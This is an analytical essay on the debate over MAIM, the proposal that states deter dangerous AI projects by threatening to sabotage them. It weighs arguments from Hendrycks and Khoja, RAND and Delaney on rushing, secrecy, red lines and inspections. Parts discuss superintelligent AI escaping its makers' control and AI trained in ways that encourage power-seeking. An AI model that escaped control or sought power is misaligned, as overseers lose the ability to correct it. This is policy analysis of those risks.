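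States might solve this by making the slower method acceptable to the rival. In the interview, Hendrycks suggested that states could tolerate a superintelligence project much later if they ran it jointly or agreed to share the benefits. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly says that any future recursion should happen under close oversight and after long preparation, when competition no longer pushes leaders to accept high risks. A threat to attack a recursion would give the target much more reason to choose the slower method if it came with an offer to accept a later project on such terms.

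The safer method also has to be good enough to compete. If keeping people in charge delays a project by a few months, a target might accept that to avoid sabotage. But if the delay is several years, the target's leaders may decide that the slow method amounts to losing, and they were reckless because they feared losing.

### What hardening costs and what it reveals

A rival that insists on going ahead will probably try to protect its project. Hendrycks and Khoja count this as a benefit, because the money and staff that go into protection can't go into research. So the threat could slow the project even if nobody attacked it. The effect should be strongest while a project is poorly defended, since its owners would have the most protection to build. But if the project's leaders take the money from safety research, protecting the project also makes it more dangerous.

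Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if a state hardens its project, ignores requests for openness and refuses to negotiate even after several limited attacks, its rivals will know that it is hostile and can justify stronger measures. Refusing to cooperate even after several attacks would be fairly good evidence of hostility, but hardening alone would be weak evidence, because an innocent project also needs protection. Hendrycks wants AI companies to guard their models against terrorists and insiders, and a rival watching from outside may struggle to tell whether new fences and security checks are meant to stop thieves or a foreign army.

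If the hardening succeeds, the threatening state can no longer rely on cyberattacks or covert sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could well happen. A large project with government backing might use enough AI systems to find and fix its software flaws that even a major power couldn't break in, and AI-assisted surveillance could make covert sabotage much harder. They also note that cyberattacks have seldom done severe, targeted damage, even in wars involving the states that are best at them. MAIM would then depend on missiles alone, an arrangement they call dangerously unstable. They imagine a state that mistakenly believes its rival is training the rival's most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat believable, the state considers firing missiles at the building, which would risk a nuclear war. The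 regime could become unstable even if only some states lost the ability to sabotage covertly.

Hendrycks and Khoja come close to conceding the point when they write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This is why the request to leave data centres unhardened is so important to MAIM. A target that spends more on hardening slows its own project down, but this is only somewhat reassuring because it also leaves its rivals fewer options short of war.

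### From threats to inspections

Neither camp expects sabotage threats to hold superintelligence back forever. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will last for some years, until states can move to a system with stronger verification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that the time is limited because researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power, chips keep improving, and developers are learning to spread training across many sites. Eventually a project will be able to pass today's frontier without a giant data centre, leaving rivals no obvious target.

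Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threats would help bring about verification. A cautious state won't agree to halt its own project unless it can detect and stop cheating by others, and the ability to sabotage a cheat's project gives it a way to stop them. States also have little reason to build inspection systems while nothing forces them to, but a state that fears sabotage can be open about its project to show that it is harmless. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes measures such as checking where AI chips are and using AI systems to help inspect data centres. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks describes an inspection in which an AI system reads a project's code and reports only whether it complies with the rules. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand such checks from each other.

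An ordinary inspection may reveal trade secrets and show a possible attacker exactly where a project is vulnerable, so a government that expects sabotage has more reason than most to keep inspectors out. Inspections would be much less dangerous if an AI inspector could give a one-word report, confirming that no recursion was under way and revealing nothing else. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and Hendrycks presents the technique as something to work on as the technology allows.

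Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think threats and cooperation could support each other, because threats would give states more time and cooperation would help them use it better. But they also think threats could create enough hostility to make most cooperation impossible. States might not use all the extra time for safety, either. A state in a standoff wants AI systems that favour its side, police its rivals and win against a powerful opponent, and training for those goals may encourage the systems to seek power. They admit that states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much danger a standoff would add. They confidently recommend cooperation but leave open whether states should pursue deterrence at all.

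Whether sabotage threats lower the risk depends largely on how soon inspections follow them. Spying and hacking can start without an agreement between governments, but inspections need unfinished technology and a treaty that nobody has signed. Until inspections begin, a target would have reason to fear sabotage and no accepted way to prove that its project was harmless, so it might decide that the best protection was to hide the project or speed it up.

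## The case that sabotage threats raise the risk

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three strategists at RAND, argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that halting an AI project is about as bad for a state as being attacked, because it loses the project either way. Supporters of MAIM expect the threat of sabotage to make a state stop, but on this argument the state has little reason to, and may as well carry on and hope to finish first.

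Suppose a government values finishing first at 100 and thinks it has a 10% chance of doing so before a rival disables its project. If an attack would destroy only the project, continuing is worth 10 on average and stopping is worth nothing. Even a 1% chance would be worth taking. Stopping becomes the better choice only if an attack would also do the government further harm that it values at more than about 11. Denial alone, which only destroys the project, doesn't do that harm, so the threatening state would have to add punishment, which is more likely to start a war.

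A government does lose slightly less by stopping its project early than by waiting for a rival to sabotage it. It keeps its money, chips and staff and can use them for other kinds of AI. If the threats are mutual, stopping may also persuade the rival to stop, while waiting to be attacked gains nothing in return. But these advantages matter less the more a government values finishing first, and "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, predicts that governments will value it enormously.

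### The reward for finishing first

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) restated the critique and added a reason why the target might hurry rather than just carry on. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. Its project would be exposed to sabotage until that point, so finishing sooner would shorten the exposure.

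Suppose a careful project needs 24 months, including nine months of safety testing, and a rival has a 5% chance each month of permanently disabling it. The project has a 29% chance of finishing, which rises to 46% if its leaders skip the testing. Without the threat of sabotage, testing would only shorten their lead, but with it, testing also makes them much more likely to lose the whole project.

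This assumes that hurrying doesn't make an attack more likely. "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, recommends that states aim their threats at an intelligence recursion, which is also the fastest method. If hurrying raised the monthly chance of a disabling attack from 5% to more than about 8%, the hurried project would be less likely to finish than the careful one. A threat can therefore discourage hurrying if the rival can detect the hurry and responds to it. If the rival can't tell a hurried project from a careful one, the threat encourages hurrying.

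According to the RAND argument, a threatened state has a reason to save time. But the state might do that by buying more chips or moving engineers from other work, so the argument doesn't show that it would cut safety work. Evidence from comparable programmes is needed to tell whether threatened projects take less care.

### Secrecy and arms racing

Mazarr warns that threats of disruption may encourage "secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability", quoting with approval a summary he asked ChatGPT to write. He argues at some length that threats would make crises more dangerous, but only asserts that they would encourage secrecy and arms racing.

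Two other critics, Wildeford and Delaney, make a better argument about secrecy in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They suggest that if the United States refused to accept MAIM, it could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden them, and deliberately make it difficult for a rival to judge how advanced they were and where to strike. They call this risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. They don't predict that Washington would choose this option, but if outside analysts can think of it, a threatened government could too.

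Sabotage threats can also lead to escalating secrecy. A state that hides its project to avoid sabotage leaves its rival with less information, and the rival may respond by spying more aggressively or planning to attack earlier. Either response gives the first state more reason to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a sabotage regime works only if projects are secure against terrorists but still vulnerable to rival states. A target that fears sabotage has a strong reason to tighten security beyond that level. The paper calls for early agreements against secret projects.

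None of these critics explains how sabotage threats would cause an arms race. One possibility is that a state expecting to lose half its data centres in an attack would build twice as many. If the attack never came, it would have twice the computing power it had planned for, and its rival would see a faster competitor. But data centres are so expensive that few states could afford many spares.

### A hair-trigger balance

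Crisis instability exists when each side in a crisis does better by acting first. The RAND authors argue that MAIM would create it because nobody would know when a rival's project had become dangerous. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they describe each side watching the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr contrasts this with the nuclear standoff, in which neither superpower could gain by striking first. A president who saw an ambiguous warning could wait, because the country could still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a leader who sees an ambiguous sign of an intelligence recursion may not be able to wait, since a rival that completes one can no longer be stopped. A careful leader would want to wait longer when the evidence is weaker, but the longer delay might be more dangerous.

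Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, keeps changing, and they think escalation is quite plausible eventually if states maintain their threats as AI changes. They also recall a worry from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. The main drawback of sabotage threats is a higher risk of war, and how much higher depends on how well states can judge what is happening in each other's projects.

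A crisis could also make the AI itself more dangerous. If a government believed that an attack was days away and its own project was nearly ready, it might start a recursion at once with whatever safeguards it had. This would be the worst form of rushing, because it would leave no time for testing. This argument isn't in the RAND paper, but it follows from the veto that Mazarr describes.

### Whether the race is to blame

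Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that complaints about MAIM often apply to racing to superintelligence in general. They argue that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states towards early or mistaken attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also reject the RAND authors' description of sabotage threats as unilateral and coercive, arguing that a state that threatens to stop a rival's bid for total dominance is defending itself against coercion.

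This is a good reply to the argument about crises, since an agreed escalation ladder could reduce the danger of attacks that would happen anyway. It is a weaker reply to the argument about haste. In a race, each state already has one reason to skip nine months of testing, because its rival might finish first. The fear of sabotage gives it a second reason. That fear also affects projects that aren't bidding for dominance, because their leaders can't be sure the rival knows that they aren't.

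The reply also assumes that there is a race for the threats to moderate. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought there was not yet a race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and between countries, and many developers were releasing their best models for anyone to download. They cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was racing. They warn that if a state starts racing because it believes its rival will, it may cause the race it feared.

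Sabotage threats could do the same. MAIM depends on leaders believing that superintelligence would be either decisive or extremely dangerous, and a leader who comes to believe it would be decisive also has a reason to build it. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see AI as a gradual competition in which spreading the technology through the economy matters as much as having the best model. An American threat to bomb Chinese data centres could persuade Beijing that it had underestimated the value of superintelligence. A leader persuaded mainly of the danger would have less reason to race, so how the threatening government explains its purpose could matter a lot.

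But threats add less risk if states will soon be racing hard anyway. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, predicts that competition between the leading AI powers will intensify as AGI comes closer. Threats do the most harm if they come early and frighten a state that would otherwise have developed AI more slowly.

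### Mazarr's restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative is based on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, rather than through the sudden leap that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. An AI system might quickly propose a new weapon or drug, but people would still have to test and manufacture it, which could take years. Mazarr thinks subjects such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to give either side a sudden and complete advantage.

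If this is right, one state may never become able to dominate all the others, so its rivals may never have to strike to stop it. The more immediate dangers would be separate incidents that add up. A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen, criminals might attack a power grid, or a model might cause damage that nobody intended. Attacking another state's data centres would do little to prevent most of these.

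Mazarr proposes four measures that make up a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The first reverses MAIM by having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would back this promise by being open about their intentions and working together on shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. A target that believed the promise would no longer need to finish its project before an attack. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough.

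The second measure is better intelligence about AI projects in China and elsewhere, along with systems for detecting misuse and loss of control. A government that knows how advanced its rival is is less likely to hurry because of a rumour. The third is continued investment, so that the United States never falls far enough behind to do something desperate. Investment could reduce panic, but it gives neither state a reason to slow down. If both invest heavily to avoid falling behind, they may end up in something much like a race.

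Resilience is the fourth measure and the one Mazarr considers most important. It includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, defending them against physical and digital attack, and building in spare capacity. It also includes measures for society as a whole, such as stronger cybersecurity and disaster recovery, and work on keeping AI systems under control. Mazarr wants any attacker to expect retaliation, as in the Cold War. A project that can survive an attack doesn't have to finish before one, so its leaders could complete the nine months of testing.

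The comparison to nuclear weapons is flawed because a protected AI project keeps improving, whereas a missile submarine can sit safely under the sea for years without becoming a greater threat to rivals. The protection that lets the project's leaders take their time would also let them finish a system that their rival sees as a threat to its survival. Whether protection calms the rival depends on whether progress is gradual, as Mazarr forecasts. If an intelligence recursion could produce a large lead within months, a well-protected project might alarm rivals more than any other kind.

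The measures also conflict with each other. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its intentions and learn as much as possible about Chinese projects, but also to hide parts of its own. If China hid parts of its projects too, both countries would find it harder to get the intelligence that is supposed to reassure them. Mazarr criticises threats for encouraging secrecy, yet recommends some secrecy as a defence against them. A government might reduce this problem by hiding the location of its backup data centres while letting inspectors see what its AI systems were doing, but Mazarr doesn't set out such an arrangement.

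Promises between governments would also leave commercial pressure in place. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that even if the United States and China could convince each other that neither sought a decisive military advantage, they might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons. According to the paper, this would probably be safer than an arms race but could still end in catastrophe.

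### Riding out a rival's success

A state may also hurry because it expects the first to finish to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a way to make finishing second less disastrous. Mueller also co-wrote the original RAND critique with two others. Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. This is meant to avoid disaster whichever country finishes first and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards.

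Good defences could reduce the motive to rush. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a state a payoff of zero if it holds back while its rival races. MAIM would raise that payoff through sabotage, while Frelinger and Mueller would raise it by helping the state cope with the rival's success. Good defences would also lower the rival's payoff for racing alone, because it could no longer expect to dominate others. If both payoffs changed enough, neither state would need to threaten the other.

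The strategy doesn't try to slow AI progress, so any reduction in risk must come from more careful work or a lower chance of war. In the earlier two-state example, a race without threats carried a 17.5% risk of catastrophe, and mutual threats reduced this to 15.9%, not counting any added risk of war. To do equally well without a delay, Rideout would have to make both states' AI 9% less likely to cause a catastrophe. That could happen if leaders used their greater security to test more, but it might not if they felt secure enough to go ahead with a system they would otherwise have worried about.

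In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), also writing for RAND, gives leaders a more selfish reason to take care. The paper compares AI competition to a marathon won by the country with the largest benefits after subtracting its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. It draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some technological systems are so complex that serious accidents are bound to happen. A country that prepares for AI accidents might therefore overtake one that reached advanced AI sooner. According to RAND's summary, even a modest advantage in resilience could be enough in plausible intermediate scenarios.

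A government that believed this would have less reason to rush and more reason to fund safety work. But the argument holds only if a long competition follows the initial race, so it applies to accidents that damage a country's economy or infrastructure but leave it able to recover. If one state's superintelligence gave it permanent control over the others, or escaped everyone's control, the better-prepared country would have no chance to catch up. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy has a similar limit, because weapons that can counter an enemy's AI may be useless against an AI that its makers no longer control.

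### Hardening as a remedy or a danger

The resilience Mazarr proposes depends on measures that states would have to forgo under MAIM. A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's essay wrote that states should keep their projects vulnerable even if technical progress made this unnecessary. They could do this by keeping their computing power in a few large sites, revealing how much they had, and not hardening it. Mazarr would disperse and harden the same sites. A state that tried to combine the two approaches could be attacked before its new defences were finished, because its rival might see them as preparation for a bid for dominance.

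Hendrycks and Khoja warn in AI Frontiers that an "opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. This is a serious objection to Mazarr's plan, because hardening leaves a frightened rival fewer options short of a missile strike. It is less clear that the warning supports MAIM, because states could hide and harden their projects with or without sabotage threats.

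| | Visible and vulnerable projects | Hidden and hardened projects |
|---|---|---|
| States threaten sabotage | MAIM as its supporters intend it | MAIM as its critics expect it to turn out |
| States don't threaten sabotage | Roughly the situation in 2025 | Close to Mazarr's proposal |

Hendrycks and Khoja compare the top left of the table with the right-hand side, and they may well be right that the top left is safer. But a government can't choose the top left directly, because it decides only whether to make threats, and the target then decides whether to hide. A threat gives the target a new reason to hide, in addition to others such as theft and terrorism. If most targets hide, a threat will likely lead to the top right, where states have both the threats and the opaque race that Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

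MAIM's supporters can reply that the bottom left wouldn't last, because governments will guard AI more closely as it becomes more important, and a state that hasn't agreed on any rules will find it harder to object. This is plausible, and it makes timing important again. An agreement to leave projects visible would help whether or not states threatened sabotage, and it might be easier to reach before anyone had made a threat.

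### Choosing the comparison

MAIM can look better than a race but worse than a negotiated agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by two MIRI researchers, rates four courses of action governments might take. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck in harmful conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
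| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| American national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

MIRI rates sabotage threats better than an American national project on loss of control and lock-in, and no worse on anything else. Compared with lightly regulated private development, it judges that threats reduce the danger from AI but increase the danger of war. It rates an agreed halt better than threats on both dangers. These ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and MIRI campaigns for a halt. The ratings also assume that states have already agreed to a halt, and the paper lists the difficulty of reaching that agreement as the main drawback of a halt.

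The RAND critics mostly compare MAIM with a race calmed by restraint and resilience, while Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with an uncontrolled race in which states may attack each other anyway. Each comparison favours the side that makes it, and a fairer one would include the chance that efforts to calm the race fail.

In the earlier example, an agreement that slowed both states as much as the threats did, without making them rush, would reduce the risk from 17.5% to about 12.3%. Seeking an agreement without making threats would be better than mutual threats if it had more than a 30% chance of success and failure left the states in an ordinary race. If the threats also added a two-percentage-point risk of war, even an attempt that was certain to fail would be slightly better than mutual threats.

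States can also make threats while they negotiate, so it matters how threats affect the talks. Suppose an agreement has a 50% chance without threats. If threats left that chance unchanged, they would reduce the overall risk from 14.9% to 14.1%, because they would provide some protection if the talks failed. If they lowered the chance of an agreement to below about 29%, they would raise the risk. These figures leave out any added risk of war, which would make threats harder to justify.

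Negotiated restraint would probably need some kind of threat too, because states will want a way to punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but note that few people have proposed anything more concrete for AI. Unlike sabotage, sanctions don't give the target a reason to shut inspectors out of its project. If they were strong enough to deter cheating, an agreement could slow both states without giving either the same reason to hide or hurry. But sanctions take time to hurt, and a state that expected to finish building superintelligence within a few months might decide to endure them.

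## The case that the threats would not work as proposed

The effect of a sabotage threat depends on what the target's leaders believe. If they expect no attack, the threat does little to slow them down or hurry them. If they expect an attack but think they can survive or outrun it, they have a reason to hurry and none to stop. With no slowing to offset it, even a little rushing would make the threat harmful. Critics who doubt that MAIM would take hold describe both kinds of failure.

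### What nuclear deterrence could rely on

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation almost certain, and ask whether a standoff over AI projects would share them.

| Feature of the nuclear standoff | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| The red line is clear: a launch | No, because AI improves gradually |
| States can see an attack coming | No, because work could be hidden and its danger is hard to judge |
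| The victim knows who attacked | No, because AI could imitate another state's methods |
| The means to retaliate survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Unclear, because a state could rebuild data centres or move its training runs |
| Weapons stay under their owner's control | Unclear, because AI systems might escape it |
| Both sides understand all of this | Not yet |

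Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard for judging MAIM. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, so a state must know who attacked it and keep enough weapons to hit back. MAIM depends on pre-emption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state can disable a data centre without first surviving an attack or identifying the attacker. This answers the objections about attribution and survival well. The risk of losing control of AI is, if anything, a reason to threaten sabotage.

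The other gaps matter more because pre-emption also needs those features. The threatening state has to know which development it would act against, detect it in advance and be able to stop it, and the target has to expect all this. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes.

Zvi Mowshowitz worries in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the threats require too much shared understanding. Every state that might race has to believe that some rival takes superintelligence seriously and would try to stop the project, and that the attempt would either succeed or end in total war. Mowshowitz points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after gambling, correctly, that nobody would do enough to prevent it. Even a state that fully intends to carry out its threat could fail to convince anyone.

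There is some evidence that people in China doubt an intelligence explosion is possible. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. One of them, a professor from China, said that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese companies mostly want applications that make money. This is one person's impression, and it is more than a year old. If Chinese leaders thought the same way, an American threat would neither slow their projects nor speed them up. But it could still lead to war, because the United States might attack a project whose leaders had never taken the threat seriously.

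The threatening state may also back down. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review kept open the option of answering a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In the later review of the debate, Delaney adds that China seems to have no long-range missile that Washington could be sure was carrying a conventional warhead. China would therefore find it hard to use the missile step of the escalation ladder against American soil, and American leaders presumably know this.

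### A line that a rival can approach in small steps

David Abecassis, who wrote the paper *Refining MAIM* for MIRI, tests the proposal against the general theory of deterrence, so the reply about retaliation doesn't help here. Abecassis gives seven conditions for success:

1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
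4. It is believably able to carry out the threat.
5. It is believably willing to do so.
6. The penalty outweighs what the target would gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks MAIM's main problem is that it lacks a clear, effective and monitorable red line. MAIM's supporters want to draw the line at an intelligence recursion, which is about the latest point at which a state could react. A company may already be using AI systems to write ordinary software autonomously, and it could switch the same systems to AI research with little warning.

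A project can also approach a recursion through "salami slicing", taking steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. If a laboratory hands a few more per cent of its research to AI each month, no month looks very different from the one before. Aggressors have used the same tactic against Ukraine and Taiwan. But the project has to move gradually, because a sudden jump would give it away. The threat might therefore slow the project a little, without giving it an obvious reason to cut safety work.

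Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, creates other difficulties. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too, so a ban on improving AI research ability would also block a lot of ordinary progress. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. They also keep improving a model after its main training, through further tuning and software that lets it use tools, so a model that was below the line when inspectors tested it might later cross it.

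The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts. They disagreed on whether red lines for automated AI research were a good idea, and even those in favour saw problems. A forecaster told them, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to capture. A score on a test is easy to check, but a project could stay below it and still be dangerous. Another interviewee worried that a red line set early would block useful work and one set late would be useless. Five interviewees preferred rules that make companies report what they are doing. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of what the objections are than of how common they are.

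A foreign government would find such a line even harder to monitor. According to the paper that proposed MAIM, the threat of attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a recursion it can't detect, and it may need inspections to detect one. The state could instead threaten things it can see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis calls this blackmail, which states have reason to resist, and warns that any openness won this way would need to be checked very carefully.

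The circularity is only partial, because spies can provide some evidence before inspectors arrive, and a threat may deter even if detection is far from certain. In Gan's example, two countries have agreed to pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1 if the other finds out in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%.

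The 32% figure depends on the pause being attractive. If a government valued the pause at only 1.5, perhaps because it suspected its rival of cheating, the chance of detection would have to be 77%. A state that stops because of a threat, with no agreement and little view of what its rival is doing, is probably closer to this case. At 32% detection, a country that cheated anyway would still go undetected about two times in three.

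Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, which bears on the conditions about ability and penalty. Abecassis cites tabletop exercises in which sabotage slowed AI work without stopping it, and the Stuxnet worm, which probably reached only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it might have hit. If a target expects to be attacked and to carry on afterwards, the threat's only effect is to make it rush.

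Abecassis thinks the last condition may or may not hold. Governments often avoid risk, so one with a 10% chance of finishing first might decide against racing even if the expected benefit justified the risk. This weakens the RAND argument that a threatened state may as well carry on. But private companies do most AI development, and a government afraid of falling behind may let them continue. Neither power is content with its position, since Beijing also wants to match or overtake the United States through technology and Washington has reasons to use AI against a rising China.

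### Vague lines and warning attacks

MAIM's supporters deny that a threat needs a precise red line. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

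These examples show that a threat can be vague about how much of something is too much. They are less useful for judging threats against an activity that looks like normal business until a late stage. The power grid example also weakens the case for MAIM, because Washington could protect its data centres with the same vague nuclear threat.

If a threat were vague about what would trigger sabotage, cautious leaders would probably stop well short of the trigger while reckless ones kept advancing. The vagueness would also make it harder to steer a worried rival towards a safer method, because its leaders couldn't tell whether a more careful project would be spared.

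Hendrycks and Khoja expect talks between governments to make a vague line clearer over time. If talks fail, the target can still learn from early acts of sabotage that it has gone too far. Delaney agrees that China would probably start with cyberattacks and other small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action. A target that had dismissed earlier warnings as bluff might still take the next one seriously.

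An attack can establish a limit on AI development only if the target recognises it as an attack and understands what provoked it. If a spoiled training run looks like a software fault, the project slows, but its leaders don't know they have been warned. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can deter even if the target doesn't know which state is responsible, but the attacker must still reveal that it was sabotage. This also reveals a weakness, which the target can repair before the next attempt. A mild first attack might persuade a wavering government to negotiate, but a determined government would conclude that it should hurry and improve its defences.

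Detecting a recursion and responding to it would take time. If spies needed two months to confirm it, leaders took a month to decide, and each of three steps on the escalation ladder lasted a month, the whole sequence would take six months. That would be manageable if the recursion lasted a year or more. If it lasted only three months, the attacker would have to skip the mild steps and go straight to the most dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect a recursion to last months or years, concede that drawing the line there may be too late. In that case, they say, the inspections and other forms of openness that MAIM encourages could help states enforce an earlier line.

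### Delaney's odds

Delaney's review breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises, with the United States as the leader in AI and China as the state threatening sabotage.

The first premise is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney gives this a 70% chance. Chinese intelligence will follow American AI closely, but influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's methods lead to superintelligence. Even if they knew how far American AI had progressed, they might not know what that would mean for China.

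The second premise is that, if China expected this, it would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. Delaney gives this a 60% chance. China would have a strong motive, since no American promise could bind the United States once it was dominant. But China might fear escalation, or hope to keep up by copying and stealing American models. The third premise, which Delaney also puts at 60%, is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, though hawks could still prevail if backing down looked weak.

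Multiplying the three gives Delaney's figure of about 25% for a delay of at least six months, but the delay is already part of the second premise. Taken literally, the chance of the delay is 70% × 60%, or 42%. The 42% then divides into two very different outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not delay American AI by six months | 58% |
| China delays it and the United States backs down | 25% |
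| China delays it and the United States carries on | 17% |

The last outcome is the most worrying for AI safety. The United States would have lost at least six months and decided to continue, knowing that more attacks were likely, so it would have strong reasons to hide its work and make up the lost time. The first outcome could also be harmful, because it includes attacks that alarm the United States but delay its projects by only a few weeks.

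Delaney treats the premises as largely independent but admits that they affect each other. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate fiercely. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct as long as each one really is the chance of a premise given the ones before it, which is how Delaney defines them. Multiplying would be wrong if each premise had been estimated separately, because three events with separate chances of 70%, 60% and 60% could all happen together as often as 60% of the time, or never.

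A harder problem is that the 25% leaves out some of the benefit of deterrence, because the most successful threat would count as a failure. If Washington expected China to attack and expected to give way, Delaney writes, its best plan might be not to race, or at least not visibly. China would then have no reason to attack, and the second premise would be false even though the threat had worked. However, a government that raced in secret would have avoided the attack without slowing down.

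One reader of Delaney's review raises the total to about 60%, mainly because cyberattacks and similar sabotage seem so likely, but gives the most extreme attacks only a 20% chance. The same reader thinks the premises are highly correlated, and expects a few years of constant low-level sabotage, ending when training becomes cheap enough to hide or defences become too good. Superintelligence would then be developed very fast, probably in secret and under great pressure. In this forecast, sabotage slows development at first but leads to a rush later, at the most dangerous moment. Another reader thinks 70% is too high for the first premise, because Chinese technology executives can always assure the leadership that they are only slightly behind.

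Delaney compares three scenarios to judge whether MAIM is desirable, which is a separate question from whether it is likely. If MAIM escalates into a nuclear war, the value of the outcome depends on how bad the war would be, especially for the long-term future. If MAIM succeeds and the United States and China agree on a long slowdown, the value is the chance of solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the two countries share. If China does not attack and the United States races ahead, the value is the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates.

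For example, suppose the chance of solving alignment is 50% in a race and 80% after a slowdown, and that a nuclear war is worth nothing. Someone who values the shared future and the American one equally should prefer MAIM unless its chance of ending in war is above 37.5%. If the slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment only to 55%, that limit falls to about 9%. Someone who values the shared future half as much as the American one should reject MAIM in both cases, even if it carried no risk of war.

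Delaney acknowledges less clear-cut outcomes, such as a limited war or a race that continues without a winner. These matter a lot here because the three main scenarios don't cover a United States that is attacked but continues its AI project. In that case, the attacks might allow some extra time, but the chance of solving alignment could still fall below 50% if the Americans used it to build defences and then skipped their tests.

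### Moving the line back to chips and data centres

Abecassis proposes to repair MAIM by setting the threshold for sabotage much earlier. States would threaten sabotage over advanced chip factories, or over the concentration of chips in data centres large enough for frontier AI. Rivals can see both, and nobody can currently build frontier AI without them. The aim would also change from deterring the last step towards superintelligence to preventing advanced AI altogether.

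A draft treaty suggests how early such a line might be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It would allow groups of more than 16 top-end 2025 chips, which together cost about $500,000 that year, only at monitored sites. Two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, each took at least four times as much computation as the ban would allow. Members could disrupt a violator's project if diplomacy and sanctions failed, so sabotage would be the last resort under a treaty that the members had already accepted.

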